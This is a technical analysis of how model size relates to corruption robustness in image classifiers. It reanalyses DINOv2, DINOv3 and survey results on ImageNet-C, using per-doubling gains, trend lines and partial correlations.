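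*DINOv2* measured the benefit of distillation by also training a ViT-L from scratch. Its clean accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 86.3% for the distilled ViT-L and 86.5% for the ViT-g that taught it. On a combined score for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches, the ViT-L trained from scratch reached 69.5, the distilled one 74.5 and the ViT-g 77.0, so distillation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the sizes. The comparison doesn't include ImageNet-C, but if corruptions follow the same pattern, the 3.3-point ImageNet-C difference between the distilled ViT-L and the ViT-g understates the effect of size.

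A larger model did worse in the same tests. OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, which has about 1.8 billion parameters, was trained on captioned images from LAION-2B. Its mCE is 45.3, higher than the 42.7 of DINOv2's ViT-B, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. OpenCLIP is more accurate on clean images (86.2% against 84.5%), so weaker classification in general can't explain its higher corruption error.

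Linear probes can also give very different scores from fine-tuning. The masked autoencoder ViT-H had an mCE of 33.8 when He and colleagues fine-tuned it, but *DINOv2* reports 61.4 for it with a linear probe. Comparing DINOv2's 28.2 with the fine-tuned 33.8 would therefore understate DINOv2's lead when both models are tested with linear probes.

### DINOv3 and eight rivals

The widest comparison at this size comes from *DINOv3*, which covers nine models. The researchers trained a linear probe on each frozen network. They used 448-pixel images for models with 14-pixel patches and 512-pixel images for models with 16-pixel patches, so every model received 1,024 patches. The results table is ambiguous about the ImageNet-C metric, but the paper's appendix identifies it as mean corruption error (mCE).

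| Model | Parameters (billions) | What it learned from | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 6.7 | Unlabelled pictures | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | about 2 | Captioned pictures | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 | Unlabelled pictures | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | about 1 | Outputs of other vision models | 88.0 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 3 | Pictures and text | 87.9 | 29.5 |
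| SigLIP 2 | about 1 | Captioned pictures | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 7 | Unlabelled pictures | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 | Captioned pictures | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | about 1 | Unlabelled pictures | 84.8 | 40.0 |

EVA-CLIP is by far the largest model in the table and has the second-highest corruption error. AIMv2 has the same clean accuracy with a sixth of the parameters, and its mCE is 3.5 points lower. DINOv3 and Web-DINO are almost the same size, and both learned from unlabelled images with methods descended from the original DINO, but their mCEs differ by 11.6 points. The mCEs of DINOv2's two smallest models differ by about as much, and one of those models is four times the size of the other. Parameter count can't explain the gap between DINOv3 and Web-DINO, so it must come from the training images, the method or some other part of the design.

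DINOv3's 4.5-point improvement in mCE over DINOv2 is also hard to attribute to size alone. DINOv3 has six times as many parameters, but it was also pretrained on about twelve times as many images. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound scans, these were 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. Meta also added a technique that stops the network's representation of fine detail from degrading during long training runs.

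Taking the two scores from different papers would make the improvement look almost twice as large. DINOv2's ViT-g has an mCE of 28.2 in its own paper and 24.1 in the DINOv3 comparison. The later test used larger images and a revised version of the model with registers, which are extra slots where a transformer can store information about the whole image. There is no standard correction for image size, because He and colleagues found that larger images made their ViT-H worse on ImageNet-C.

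DINOv3's plain error rate is about 15.5%, close to the 16.3% of ViT-22B, which has more than three times as many parameters. The results are too close to rank the models, because Google fine-tuned ViT-22B while Meta kept DINOv3 frozen, and the two averages cover different sets of corruptions.

### Results that nobody has reported

A useful test of size would need a single model family with several members above and below a billion parameters. Meta built such a family, SEER, in 2022. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval et al., 2022) describes its seven convolutional networks, which have between 42 million and 10 billion parameters. The networks learned without labels from randomly chosen Instagram pictures, and the largest was trained on a billion of them. None was distilled from a larger one.

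After fine-tuning SEER on ImageNet-1k, Goyal and colleagues tested its robustness on six other sets of images or labels, but did not report results on ImageNet-C. On those six, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the parameter count grew by a given factor. Between 693 million and 10 billion parameters, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.8%, and ObjectNet accuracy rose from 54.3% to 60.2%.

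Another SEER experiment, which comes closer to testing corruption, measured how well the networks could match a distorted picture to its original among thousands of unrelated ones. The distortions included blur, insertions, and printing and rescanning. The precision score rose from 86.5 at 693 million parameters to 87.8 at 1.5 billion and 88.8 at 10 billion. However, the largest network received larger pictures than the other two, and matching pictures is a different task from naming the objects in them.

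DINOv3 also has smaller versions, with 21 to 840 million parameters, all distilled from the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The *DINOv3* paper's comparison of this family omits ImageNet-C. On ObjectNet, the 840-million-parameter version scores 78.6%, almost matching the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 79.0%. Corruption scores for the family would therefore partly measure how well distillation works. Google also distilled ViT-22B into a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/16, which reached 88.6% and 89.6% on clean images, but Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues give no corruption scores for them.

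DINOv2's ViT-g is the only model with more than a billion parameters on the OpenCodePapers leaderboard for ImageNet-C. The next entry, CAFormer-B36, has 99 million parameters and an mCE of 30.8, which is 2.6 points worse. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and its score is for 384-pixel images. A plot of the leaderboard's scores against model size would have a single point above a billion parameters, from a model with its own training images and method.

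## Does the gain stop above 100 million parameters?

Wang and colleagues make the strongest case that the gain stops above 100 million parameters. Their survey, titled *Larger is not Better* in August 2023, compares 32 pretrained networks on ImageNet-C and other sets of corrupted images. They found that mCE fell steadily with size up to about 100 million parameters, and that gains beyond that point were "very small". Their later tables support a weaker claim. In most families mCE keeps falling above 100 million parameters, but each further point takes many more parameters than the last, and other remedies are often more efficient.

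### The argument for a ceiling

The claim comes from a chart of mCE against parameter count. A straight line fits the points well up to about 100 million parameters. Nine of the 32 networks are larger, and they score only a little better than the best smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues also point to two transformers with nearly the same mCE, ViT-L/16, which has 304 million parameters, and BEiTv2-B, which has 87 million and first learns by filling in hidden patches of images. They take the similar scores as a sign that corruption robustness does not scale with model size.

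Much of Wang and colleagues' argument is that large networks need more computation and memory without bringing the expected benefit. Many research groups lack the resources to train such networks, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and some applications have to run on limited hardware. Their example is Noisy Student, a method that trains a network of over 480 million parameters on a vast collection of pictures labelled by another network. They would rather see researchers develop training methods that work with limited data and computing power.

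The 2023 paper's conclusions are milder than its title. It concludes that larger networks are more robust to corruption, and its only criticism is that the improvement is often disproportionately small for the increase in size.

The comparison of ViT-L/16 with BEiTv2-B is weak evidence that the gain stops above 100 million parameters, because the two networks were trained differently. Each of the nine networks above that size has a lower mCE than the next smaller member of its family.

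### Two versions with conflicting scores

The survey's scores changed a great deal between versions. A 2023 version divides each network's errors by those of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, while the September 2024 version, which has a new title, divides them by AlexNet's. Changing the baseline changes the scores, but it shouldn't normally reverse a trend.

For Swin, the trend does reverse. In the 2023 table, relative mCE rises from 100.0 to 105.1 to 105.9 across the three sizes, so the larger networks lose more accuracy under corruption. In the 2024 table, relative mCE falls from 66.7 to 58.9 to 54.8.

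Swin-L's relative score roughly halves, and the choice of baseline can't explain a change that large. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave ResNet-18 a relative mCE of 103.9 against AlexNet, so switching between these two baselines should change relative scores by only a few per cent.

BEiTv2-L changes even more, from an mCE of 77.7 to 28.6. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports 32.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C for a plain ResNet-18, which is an error rate of 67.1%. A network with 77.7% as many errors as that ResNet-18 would have an error rate of about 52%, but the 2024 table gives BEiTv2-L an error rate of 22%.

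The two tables also list different training data. The 2023 table lists Swin, BEiTv2 and ConvNeXt as trained on ImageNet-1k, whereas the 2024 table lists them as pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned. If Wang and colleagues switched to different versions of these networks, some of the improvement would come from the extra training images.

But extra images can't explain most of it, because other researchers have tested ImageNet-1k versions of several of these networks. The table converts the 2023 scores to the AlexNet scale by multiplying them by 0.847, because ResNet-18's mCE is 84.7 on that scale. The conversion is approximate because mCE averages a separate ratio for each corruption type.

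| Network | 2023 version, converted | 2024 version | Other tests, ImageNet-1k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 72 | 47.1 | 46.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 71 | 47.0 | 44.6 |
| Swin-S | 72 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| Swin-B | 71 | 44.7 | 54.4 |
| BEiTv2-L | 66 | 28.6 | – |

Even with ImageNet-1k as the only training data, ConvNeXt-B should have scored about 47, not 72. Something else in the 2023 test must have raised the error rates of these networks, but the tables don't show what. As a result, the scores of all 32 networks fall in a narrow range, from 77.7 to 94.0 on the ResNet-18 scale, so any difference between a large network and a very large one looks small. The 2024 scores agree much better with other measurements.

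The same problem affects a finding about confidence. In the 2023 version, every network had a higher calibration error on corrupted pictures than ResNet-18. In VOLO, a transformer that gathers fine detail from neighbouring parts of a picture, this error rose with size, from 2.8 to 3.6 to 3.7 times that of ResNet-18. This would be a serious drawback of large networks, but the result needs repeating because a test that causes too many errors can also make a network look overconfident.

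The ImageNet-P scores in the 2023 data contradict the idea of a ceiling. Lower scores mean more stable predictions, and BEiTv2's score falls from 28.4 at 87 million parameters to 19.9 at 304 million. Swin's falls from 41.4 at 88 million to 33.1 at 197 million.

### How a steady gain can look like a plateau

The 2024 version now plots networks with and without large-scale pretraining separately, but it still claims that larger models are not an effective solution. Its stated reason is that mCE "does not decrease linearly" as networks grow. That is true, but it would also be true if every doubling of size reduced mCE by the same amount.

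Suppose a family's mCE falls by 5 points each time its parameter count doubles:

| Parameters (millions) | mCE | Drop per 10 million added parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55 | – |
| 50 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 45 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 35 | 0.25 |

These points fall steeply at first and then flatten out when parameter count is plotted on a linear axis, but they form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width.

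The curve is mCE = a − g·log₂(N), where N is the number of parameters, g is the gain per doubling and a is a constant. Its slope is −g/(N ln 2), so an extra million parameters helps a 300-million-parameter network only a tenth as much as it helps a 30-million-parameter one. The gain does not stop at any point on the curve, and where the curve appears to bend depends on the range of the chart. If the bend appears at 100 million parameters on a chart that runs to 300 million, it will appear at 1 billion on a chart that runs to 3 billion.

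The range of sizes in the survey makes the effect stronger. The 32 networks have between 5.6 and 304 million parameters, a span of 5.8 doublings. Sizes above 100 million take up about two-thirds of a linear axis that starts at zero but cover only 1.6 of those doublings.

In the example, going from 25 to 50 million parameters adds 25 million parameters for a 5-point gain, while going from 200 to 400 million adds 200 million for the same gain. Returns on memory and computation therefore diminish, even though the gain per doubling is constant.

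### Gains per doubling in the 2024 tables

Whether real families follow such a curve is a matter of measurement. For two networks from one family, the gain per doubling is

g = (mCE of smaller − mCE of larger) / log₂(parameters of larger / parameters of smaller)

BEiTv2's mCE falls by 8.9 points as its parameter count grows 3.5-fold (1.8 doublings), or about 4.9 points per doubling. The table shows the formula's results for the 2024 scores. WIT-400M is the dataset OpenAI used to train CLIP, and ImageNet-12k is a subset of the full ImageNet collection.

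| Smaller and larger network | Pretraining pictures | Parameters (millions) | mCE | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO-D4 → D5 | None beyond ImageNet-1k | 193 → 295 | 44.8 → 42.9 | about 3 |
| MaxViT-B → L | None beyond ImageNet-1k | 119 → 212 | 46.5 → 46.0 | 0.6 |
| BEiTv2-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 87 → 304 | 37.5 → 28.6 | 4.9 |
| Swin-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 88 → 197 | 44.7 → 41.7 | 2.6 |
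| ConvNeXt-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 89 → 198 | 47.1 → 47.0 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 87 → 304 | 61.8 → 39.7 | 12.2 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/14 | WIT-400M | 87 → 304 | 50.7 → 38.7 | 6.6 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/14 | LAION-2B | 87 → 304 | 50.3 → 48.3 | 1.1 |
| ViT-L/14 → H/14 | LAION-2B | 304 → 632 | 48.3 → 39.8 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/14 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k | 87 → 304 | 46.0 → 40.0 | 3.3 |
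| ViT-L/14 → H/14 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k | 304 → 632 | 40.0 → 35.8 | 4.0 |

The larger network does better in all eleven comparisons, though the difference is tiny in ConvNeXt and MaxViT. Four of the comparisons lie entirely above 100 million parameters, and three of those show gains of about 3 points or more per doubling of parameter count, which we would not expect if gains stopped at that size.

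BEiTv2's plain error rate falls from 29.2% to 22.2%, or about 14% fewer errors per doubling of parameter count. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results imply a similar reduction, 15%, for transformers pretrained on JFT over the same range of sizes.

Some of the individual gains are less reliable than they look. The 12.2-point gain for the ImageNet-21k vision transformer is probably due more to a weak small network than to a strong large one. Its ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 82.0% for DeiT-B, which has the same number of parameters and was not trained on ImageNet-21k. The LAION-2B ViT-L/14 also scores poorly for its size, which makes the gain from the previous model look too small and the gain to the next model look too large. Over both steps, the gain is 3.7 points per doubling, close to the 3.6 in the family with additional ImageNet-12k pretraining, where the two steps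 are much more alike.

ConvNeXt looks like the clearest case of a plateau, but the figure of 0.1 is doubtful. The 2024 table gives ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L the same corruption accuracy, 63.17%, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. ConvNeXt-L's mCE is 2.7 and 2.5 points lower than ConvNeXt-B's on the survey's two other sets of corrupted pictures. The ImageNet-1k versions of the two networks also differ by 2.2 points on ImageNet-C.

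Chance differences between training runs add more uncertainty. *Suppress and Diversify* tests a training method for corruption robustness on ResNet-18 with eight random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and other random choices. Corruption accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, a spread equivalent to about 4 points of mCE. Seven of the eight runs were within 1.6 percentage points of each other, and larger networks may vary less. Even so, a half-point gap between two single MaxViT networks could reflect a small gain or none. VOLO's 1.9 points are not much more reliable, because the two sizes are only 0.6 doublings apart and the formula magnifies any error in the difference.

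There is some evidence that gains slow even when measured per doubling of parameters. In the 2024 table, Swin gains 7.0 points per doubling from S to B but only 2.6 from B to L. The ImageNet-1k versions of ConvNeXt gain 4.6, 3.3 and 1.9 points per doubling over three successive steps in size. The masked autoencoders of He and colleagues instead gain more as they grow, with 5.4 points per doubling from ViT-B to ViT-L and 7.6 from ViT-L to ViT-H, although smaller patches may have helped the largest model. The slowdown around 100 million parameters therefore occurs in some families and training methods but not in others. DINOv2 and DINOv3 reach even lower corruption errors with more than a billion parameters.

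Clean accuracy also rises in every ImageNet-21k, LAION-2B and WIT-400M pair in the 2024 table, which may explain much of the gain. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for DeiT3, a later version of DeiT, using different image changes.

### Cheaper ways to lower corruption error

Even if corruption error keeps falling above 100 million parameters, another change may be more cost-effective than adding parameters if it lowers error as much as several doublings in size would.

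Wang and colleagues' main example uses BiT, a family of ResNets that Google designed for pretraining on large collections. Their 2024 table contains a BiT-50 with 26 million parameters that learned by distillation, and several BiT networks that were simply pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned:

| Network | Method | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50 | Distillation | 26 | 82.8 | 52.8 |
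| BiT-50 | Fine-tuning | 26 | 73.6 | 70.6 |
| BiT-101 | Fine-tuning | 45 | 76.0 | 63.5 |
| BiT-152 | Fine-tuning | 937 | 78.3 | 58.9 |

Distillation lowers BiT-50's mCE by 17.8 points without adding parameters, compared with 11.7 points from fine-tuning a network 37 times as large. The small distilled network is the obvious choice of the two for a classifier that has to run on a phone or a camera.

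The comparison makes the large network look worse than it should, though. A clean accuracy of 78.3% is low for a network with 937 million parameters and ImageNet-21k pretraining. Its corruption accuracy is 53.7%, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 65.3% for a ResNet of the same depth and nearly the same size, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Their average includes four additional corruption types, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 11 points. The gap could also come from unsuitable image sizes, which may have held back the larger EfficientNets too. At 65.3%, the large network would have beaten the distilled BiT-50, which scores 58.5%.

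The small network's score also depends on a large network. According to the survey's 2023 version, BiT-50's teacher was BiT-152, which had to be trained first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to run a classifier, and the compute used for training is easier to justify when many users share the result. Distillation is less useful to a research group that can't obtain a good teacher.

PRIME is a data augmentation method, so it needs no teacher. It distorts training pictures with transformations chosen to be as random as possible within set limits. ResNet-50 trained this way has an mCE of 57.5 and a plain error rate of 45% on ImageNet-C. The survey lists the baseline for the mCE as undisclosed, but a 45% error rate corresponds to about 57 on the AlexNet scale, so the score seems comparable with others here. PRIME lowers ResNet-50's mCE by about 19 points, compared with 7.4 for moving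 to ResNet-152, and doesn't increase the compute needed to run the network.

Methods that lower corruption error without adding parameters can be combined with a larger network. Adaptive batch normalisation, for example, recalculates the statistics in a network's normalisation layers from the corrupted test images. It takes very little computation, but it needs a batch of images and doesn't work well on a single one. It lowers ResNet-18's mCE from 84.7 to 73.7, below the 76.7 of an unmodified ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many parameters. It also lowers ResNet-50's mCE to 64.9, so the larger network keeps its lead of about 8 or 9 points.

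The lowest errors in the survey still come from large networks. Noisy Student, with 480 million parameters, has an mCE of 28.3, although Wang and colleagues warn that the distortions used in its training partly overlap with those in ImageNet-C. BEiTv2-L, with 304 million, has an mCE of 28.6. The best of the 26-million-parameter networks, the distilled BiT-50, has an mCE of 52.8. It misclassifies about 42% of corrupted pictures, compared with 22% for BEiTv2-L.

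## Do larger models beat the clean-accuracy trend?

Size alone does not seem to make image classifiers more accurate on corrupted images than their clean accuracy predicts. Across 24 networks of many designs, all trained only on ImageNet-1k, parameter count has almost no relation to corruption accuracy once clean accuracy is held fixed. Within a family, the larger network typically gains two or three points more on corrupted images than the trend predicts, but errors in the test labels could produce a difference of about that much.

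### Along the line or above it

One view is that a larger network is simply a better classifier, so it follows the same clean-accuracy trend as every other network. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues reached this conclusion for networks that are small by current standards. Bhojanapalli and colleagues add some support from larger networks. When they pretrained vision transformers and ResNets on JFT-300M, error fell with size at a "relatively consistent" rate across very different test sets.

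When error on clean and corrupted pictures falls by the same proportion, the result looks much like movement along the trend line. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16, error on corrupted pictures fell by 26%, from 32.3% to 23.9%. If clean error also fell by 26%, from 15% to 11.1%, then on the probit scale clean accuracy would rise by 0.19 and corruption accuracy by 0.25, a ratio of about 1.4. That is within the range of slopes, 1.3 to 1.7, that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found for single corruptions across unrelated networks.

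Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against corruption severity for each model in six families. Larger models did better on corrupted images, and accuracy on those images generally followed clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks were the exception, because their accuracy fell less steeply at high severities.

The argument that size helps beyond improving clean accuracy is based on models such as DINOv2's ViT-g and Google's ViT-22B, which did better on corrupted or unusual pictures than smaller models with almost the same clean accuracy. If clean accuracy alone determined performance on those pictures, the smaller models should have done nearly as well.

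Comparing networks of different sizes but equal clean accuracy tests the two views more directly. If size helps beyond improving clean accuracy, the larger networks should do better on corrupted images.

### Networks with equal clean accuracy

The scores for this comparison come from *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, the September 2024 version of the survey by Wang and colleagues. Seven of its networks have clean accuracies within half a point of one another:

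| Network | Pretraining before ImageNet-1k | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-B | ImageNet-21k | 87 | 86.1 | 70.8 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet-21k | 197 | 85.8 | 67.3 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 295 | 86.1 | 66.1 |
| VOLO-D4 | None | 193 | 85.9 | 64.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B and ImageNet-12k | 87 | 85.8 | 63.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 198 | 86.3 | 63.2 |
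| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 304 | 86.3 | 61.9 |

The best network is one of the two smallest and the worst is the largest, with almost nine points between them on corrupted images. Swin-L, VOLO-D4 and ConvNeXt-L have nearly the same number of parameters, yet their scores span four points.

Larger models score lower on corrupted images in this group, but not in every group. At about 84.4% clean accuracy, a ViT-L/16 with 304 million parameters scores 68.8% on corrupted images, while MaxViT-S, with 69 million, scores 61.4%. Near 87.3%, the smaller model does better. BEiTv2-L, with 304 million parameters, scores 77.8%, while a ViT-H/14 pretrained on LAION-2B, with 632 million, scores 68.6%.

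Two vision transformers with 14-pixel patches are the closest match at the top of the table, and both have 88.0% clean accuracy. The one with 632 million parameters scores 71.8% on corrupted images, and the one with 304 million scores 72.4%. The two models trained on different sets of captioned images, so even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of size.

At a given clean accuracy, design and training evidently have a large effect on corruption accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 published models and matched 46 convolutional networks with 46 transformers of similar size. Both groups averaged 81% clean accuracy and 40 million parameters. On ImageNet-C, the transformers kept 69% of their clean accuracy and the convolutional networks kept 62%, which implies corruption accuracies of roughly 56% and 50%. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they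 could not control for the remaining differences between the groups as closely as in their other comparisons.

### Distance from the trend, by size

Matched groups use only a few networks at a time. A fitted trend allows a comparison of all of them. The 2024 tables contain 24 networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, with between 5.6 and 295 million parameters. A straight line through their scores on the probit scale is

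β(x) = Φ(1.54·Φ⁻¹(x) − 1.25)

The clean-accuracy trend predicts 52% corruption accuracy for a network with 80% clean accuracy, and 66% for one with 86%. R² is 0.87, and the predictions are typically off by about three percentage points.

Deviations from the trend line show little pattern by size. On average, the 12 networks with fewer than 30 million parameters fall 0.3 points below the line, the six with 30 to 100 million fall 0.1 below, and the six with more than 100 million sit 0.7 above. The two largest deviations belong to small networks. CoAtNet-nano, a hybrid of convolution and self-attention with 15 million parameters, beats its prediction by 6.2 points, and ResNeXt-50, with 25 million, falls short of its prediction by 6.7.

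A partial correlation condenses this comparison into one number. It measures how closely two quantities move together after removing whatever a third quantity predicts about each of them. Here, the steps are to predict size from clean accuracy, predict corruption accuracy from clean accuracy, and then correlate the two sets of misses. If S is size, C is corruption accuracy and A is clean accuracy, the result is

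r(S,C given A) = [r(S,C) − r(S,A)·r(C,A)] / √[(1 − r(S,A)²)(1 − r(C,A)²)]

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. A positive result means that larger networks do better on corrupted pictures than their clean accuracy predicts.

Across the 24 networks, size has a correlation of 0.801 with corruption accuracy and 0.842 with clean accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.933 with each other. Size here is the logarithm of parameter count, and both accuracies are on the probit scale. With clean accuracy held fixed, the partial correlation between size and corruption accuracy is only about 0.08. With 24 networks, it would have to exceed roughly 0.41 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

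The survey also includes 22 networks pretrained on larger datasets before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. Their partial correlation is higher, at about 0.24, but chance could easily produce a value that large. Their pretraining datasets differ, so the data could explain some of that small advantage.

### CNS-Bench and the DeiT3 family

*CNS-Bench* reports a partial correlation for one family, DeiT3, at five sizes (22, 39, 87, 304 and 632 million parameters). Clean accuracy rises from 81.3% to 85.1% across these sizes. With clean accuracy held fixed, the correlation between model size and accuracy on altered images is −0.358, meaning the larger networks did worse than their clean accuracy predicted. The researchers conclude that the larger networks' gains come from better clean accuracy, not from the additional parameters.

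The researchers made the altered pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, rather than taking them from ImageNet-C. They first trained a small add-on for each combination of 100 ImageNet categories and 14 changes. Each change comes in five strengths. Six of the changes are weather conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), which resemble part of ImageNet-C. The other eight are styles, such as pencil sketch, tattoo and plush toy. There is no sensor noise, blur or JPEG compression. The researchers filtered out pictures that no longer seemed to show the right object, and people who checked a sample of 300 rejected three.

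The paper calls the partial correlation of −0.358 significant but does not give the number of data points. If each network contributes one average, there are five points, and chance alone would produce a partial correlation at least that strong about 64% of the time. Counting each combination of corruption and strength separately would give 350 points, enough for significance in a standard test, but the test would treat 70 measurements of one network as if they came from 70 independent networks.

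The sign of the partial correlation between parameter count and performance on corrupted images is also uncertain. For the five DeiT3 networks, the average errors in the paper's appendix give a value of about +0.9, or about +0.6 with the logarithm of parameter count. Neither value is significant with five networks, so DeiT3 is weak evidence either way.

The ResNets in the same study support the researchers' conclusion more clearly. Clean accuracy rose from 71.5% for ResNet-18 to 81.7% for ResNet-152, but their average errors on the altered pictures were almost identical, at 49.3% and 49.8% of AlexNet's.

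### Correlations over hundreds of models

Larger studies often report how strongly robustness correlates with model size or general ability. These correlations don't show whether larger models beat the clean-accuracy trend unless the robustness measure accounts for that trend.

Hesse and colleagues define corruption robustness as corruption accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Among transformers, parameter count was "quite strongly" correlated with better scores on all their other measures, including this one. The link was weaker for convolutional networks. The pattern was similar when they analyzed transformers trained on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k separately, so larger training sets do not seem to explain it.

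The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy still depends on clean accuracy. On the line fitted to the 24 networks, a model with 76% clean accuracy keeps about 57% of that accuracy on corrupted images, and a model with 85% keeps about 75%. Larger transformers would therefore get better ratios even if they all lay exactly on the trend.

The same line fits one of their comparisons of training data. Sixteen transformers trained on ImageNet-1k averaged 81% clean accuracy and kept 69% of it on corrupted images. Sixteen similar transformers whose training included ImageNet-21k averaged 84% and kept 75%. The line predicts this rise of six percentage points from the gain in clean accuracy, so the extra images did not lift transformers above the trend in this comparison.

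Some of the study's other figures need checking. Nineteen networks trained with a long modern recipe called A1 averaged 80% clean accuracy but kept only 6% of it on ImageNet-C, while comparable networks with ordinary training kept 50%. That implies a corruption accuracy near 5% for the A1 networks, far below AlexNet's 21%. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe overfits to ordinary photographs. A fault in the test seems at least as likely, because A1-trained ResNets in *CNS-Bench* still classify most pictures of generated snow and fog correctly. Such a fault could have weakened the measured link between size and robustness among convolutional networks.

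In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how a developer can present an ordinary gain in general ability as progress on safety when an AI safety benchmark closely tracks that ability. For image classifiers, they measured ability by ImageNet accuracy. Its rank correlation was 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and −41.8% with accuracy under a standard adversarial attack. They did not report a figure for ImageNet-C, but the correlation is about 92% across the 24 networks in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

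Ren and colleagues note that early research on corruption robustness proposed measures that controlled for ability, and that later work moved away from them. Their own statistic, a rank correlation, can't show whether larger models beat the trend because it uses only the order of the scores. If each larger network in a family does better on both tests, the rank correlation is 100%, whether corruption accuracy rises slowly or steeply.

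### Slopes within families

Whether a larger network gains effective robustness over a smaller one in its family depends on the slope between them, which is the rise in corruption accuracy divided by the rise in clean accuracy, both on the probit scale. If this slope equals the trend's, the larger network has moved parallel to the trend line. If it is steeper, the network has gained effective robustness, and if it is shallower, it has lost some.

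BEiTv2 has one of the steepest slopes. On the probit scale, clean accuracy rises from 1.084 for BEiTv2-B to 1.146 for BEiTv2-L, and corruption accuracy rises from 0.546 to 0.767. Corruption accuracy therefore rises 3.6 times as much as clean accuracy, more than twice the fitted line's slope of 1.54.

The table compares the smallest and largest members of each of the 13 families in the 2024 survey whose largest member has more than 100 million parameters. Vision transformers with different pretraining count as separate families. Effective robustness is measured in percentage points relative to the line fitted to the 24 networks.

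| Smallest and largest network | Pretraining before ImageNet-1k | Clean accuracy (%) | Slope | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 → 101 | None | 79.7 → 82.2 | 3.9 | −6.7 → +1.7 |
| VOLO-D3 → D5 | None | 85.2 → 86.1 | 2.4 | −1.5 → −0.3 |
| MViTv2-B → L | None | 84.2 → 85.1 | 1.5 | +3.5 → +3.3 |
| MaxViT-S → L | None | 84.4 → 84.9 | 2.9 | −0.8 → +0.3 |
| BiT-50 → 152 | ImageNet-21k | 73.6 → 78.3 | 1.1 | +8.0 → +5.4 |
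| ViT-B/16 → L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 78.0 → 84.4 | 1.9 | +3.6 → +6.7 |
| Swin-S → L | ImageNet-21k | 83.1 → 85.8 | 1.6 | +1.4 → +1.6 |
| BEiTv2-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 86.1 → 87.4 | 3.6 | +4.4 → +8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 → 86.3 | 0.0 | −1.8 → −3.7 |
| ViT-B/16 → H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.2 → 87.2 | 2.4 | −3.9 → −0.8 |
| ViT-B/16 → H/14 | LAION-2B and ImageNet-12k | 85.8 → 88.0 | 2.2 | −2.0 → +0.5 |
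| ViT-B/16 → L/14 | WIT-400M | 85.1 → 87.6 | 2.3 | −3.9 → −0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/14 | WIT-400M and ImageNet-12k | 85.6 → 88.0 | 2.4 | −2.1 → +1.1 |

Effective robustness rises with size in 10 of the 13 families, which is the best evidence that size improves robustness beyond what the clean-accuracy trend predicts. A steep slope doesn't always put the larger network above the trend line. In the four families pretrained on captioned images, the smallest networks are two to four points below the line, and the largest only reach about the level of an ordinary network. The larger BiT is well above the line, but by less than the smaller one.

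Results for the smaller families in the survey are less encouraging. ResNet and EfficientNet have steeper slopes than the fitted line, while DenseNet, CoAtNet and EdgeNeXt have shallower ones. Larger models beat the clean-accuracy trend in 12 of all 18 families. If each family were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The families are also not fully independent, since five of the 12 are versions of the same vision transformer.

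Each slope is also weak evidence by itself. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit gives no estimate of its error. Clean accuracy near 86%, measured on 50,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.16 points. That matters little when two networks are six points apart, but VOLO-D4 and VOLO-D5 are only 0.2 points apart, with a slope of 4.1. If the true difference in clean accuracy were 0.4 points, the slope would be about 2. Chance differences between training runs add uncertainty, and in the captioned families the largest networks also have smaller patches, so they differ in more than parameter count.

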